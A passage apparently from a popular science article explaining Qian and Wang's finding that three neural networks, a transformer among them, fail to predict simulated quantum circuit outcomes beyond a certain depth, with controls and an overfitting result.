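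An unrelated calculation gives nearly the same limit. Physicists often store quantum states on ordinary computers in a compressed form, and the size of this form also begins to grow exponentially at a depth of about 1.5. This is good evidence that the limit comes from the circuits and not from the networks' wiring. Human labels and habits of photography can't explain it either, because the data came from a simulation. However, the three networks shared an optimizer, a loss function and an output stage. With a different loss function, the transformer still succeeded on shallow circuits and failed on deep ones. Qian and Wang compared the three networks at only one circuit size.

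Deep circuits still have a pattern to find, even though the learners failed to find it. Anyone who knows the circuit and has enough computing power can calculate the exact state of the two remaining qubits at any depth. When Qian and Wang trained the transformer for longer on deep circuits, it fitted its training measurements almost perfectly but did no better on new ones.
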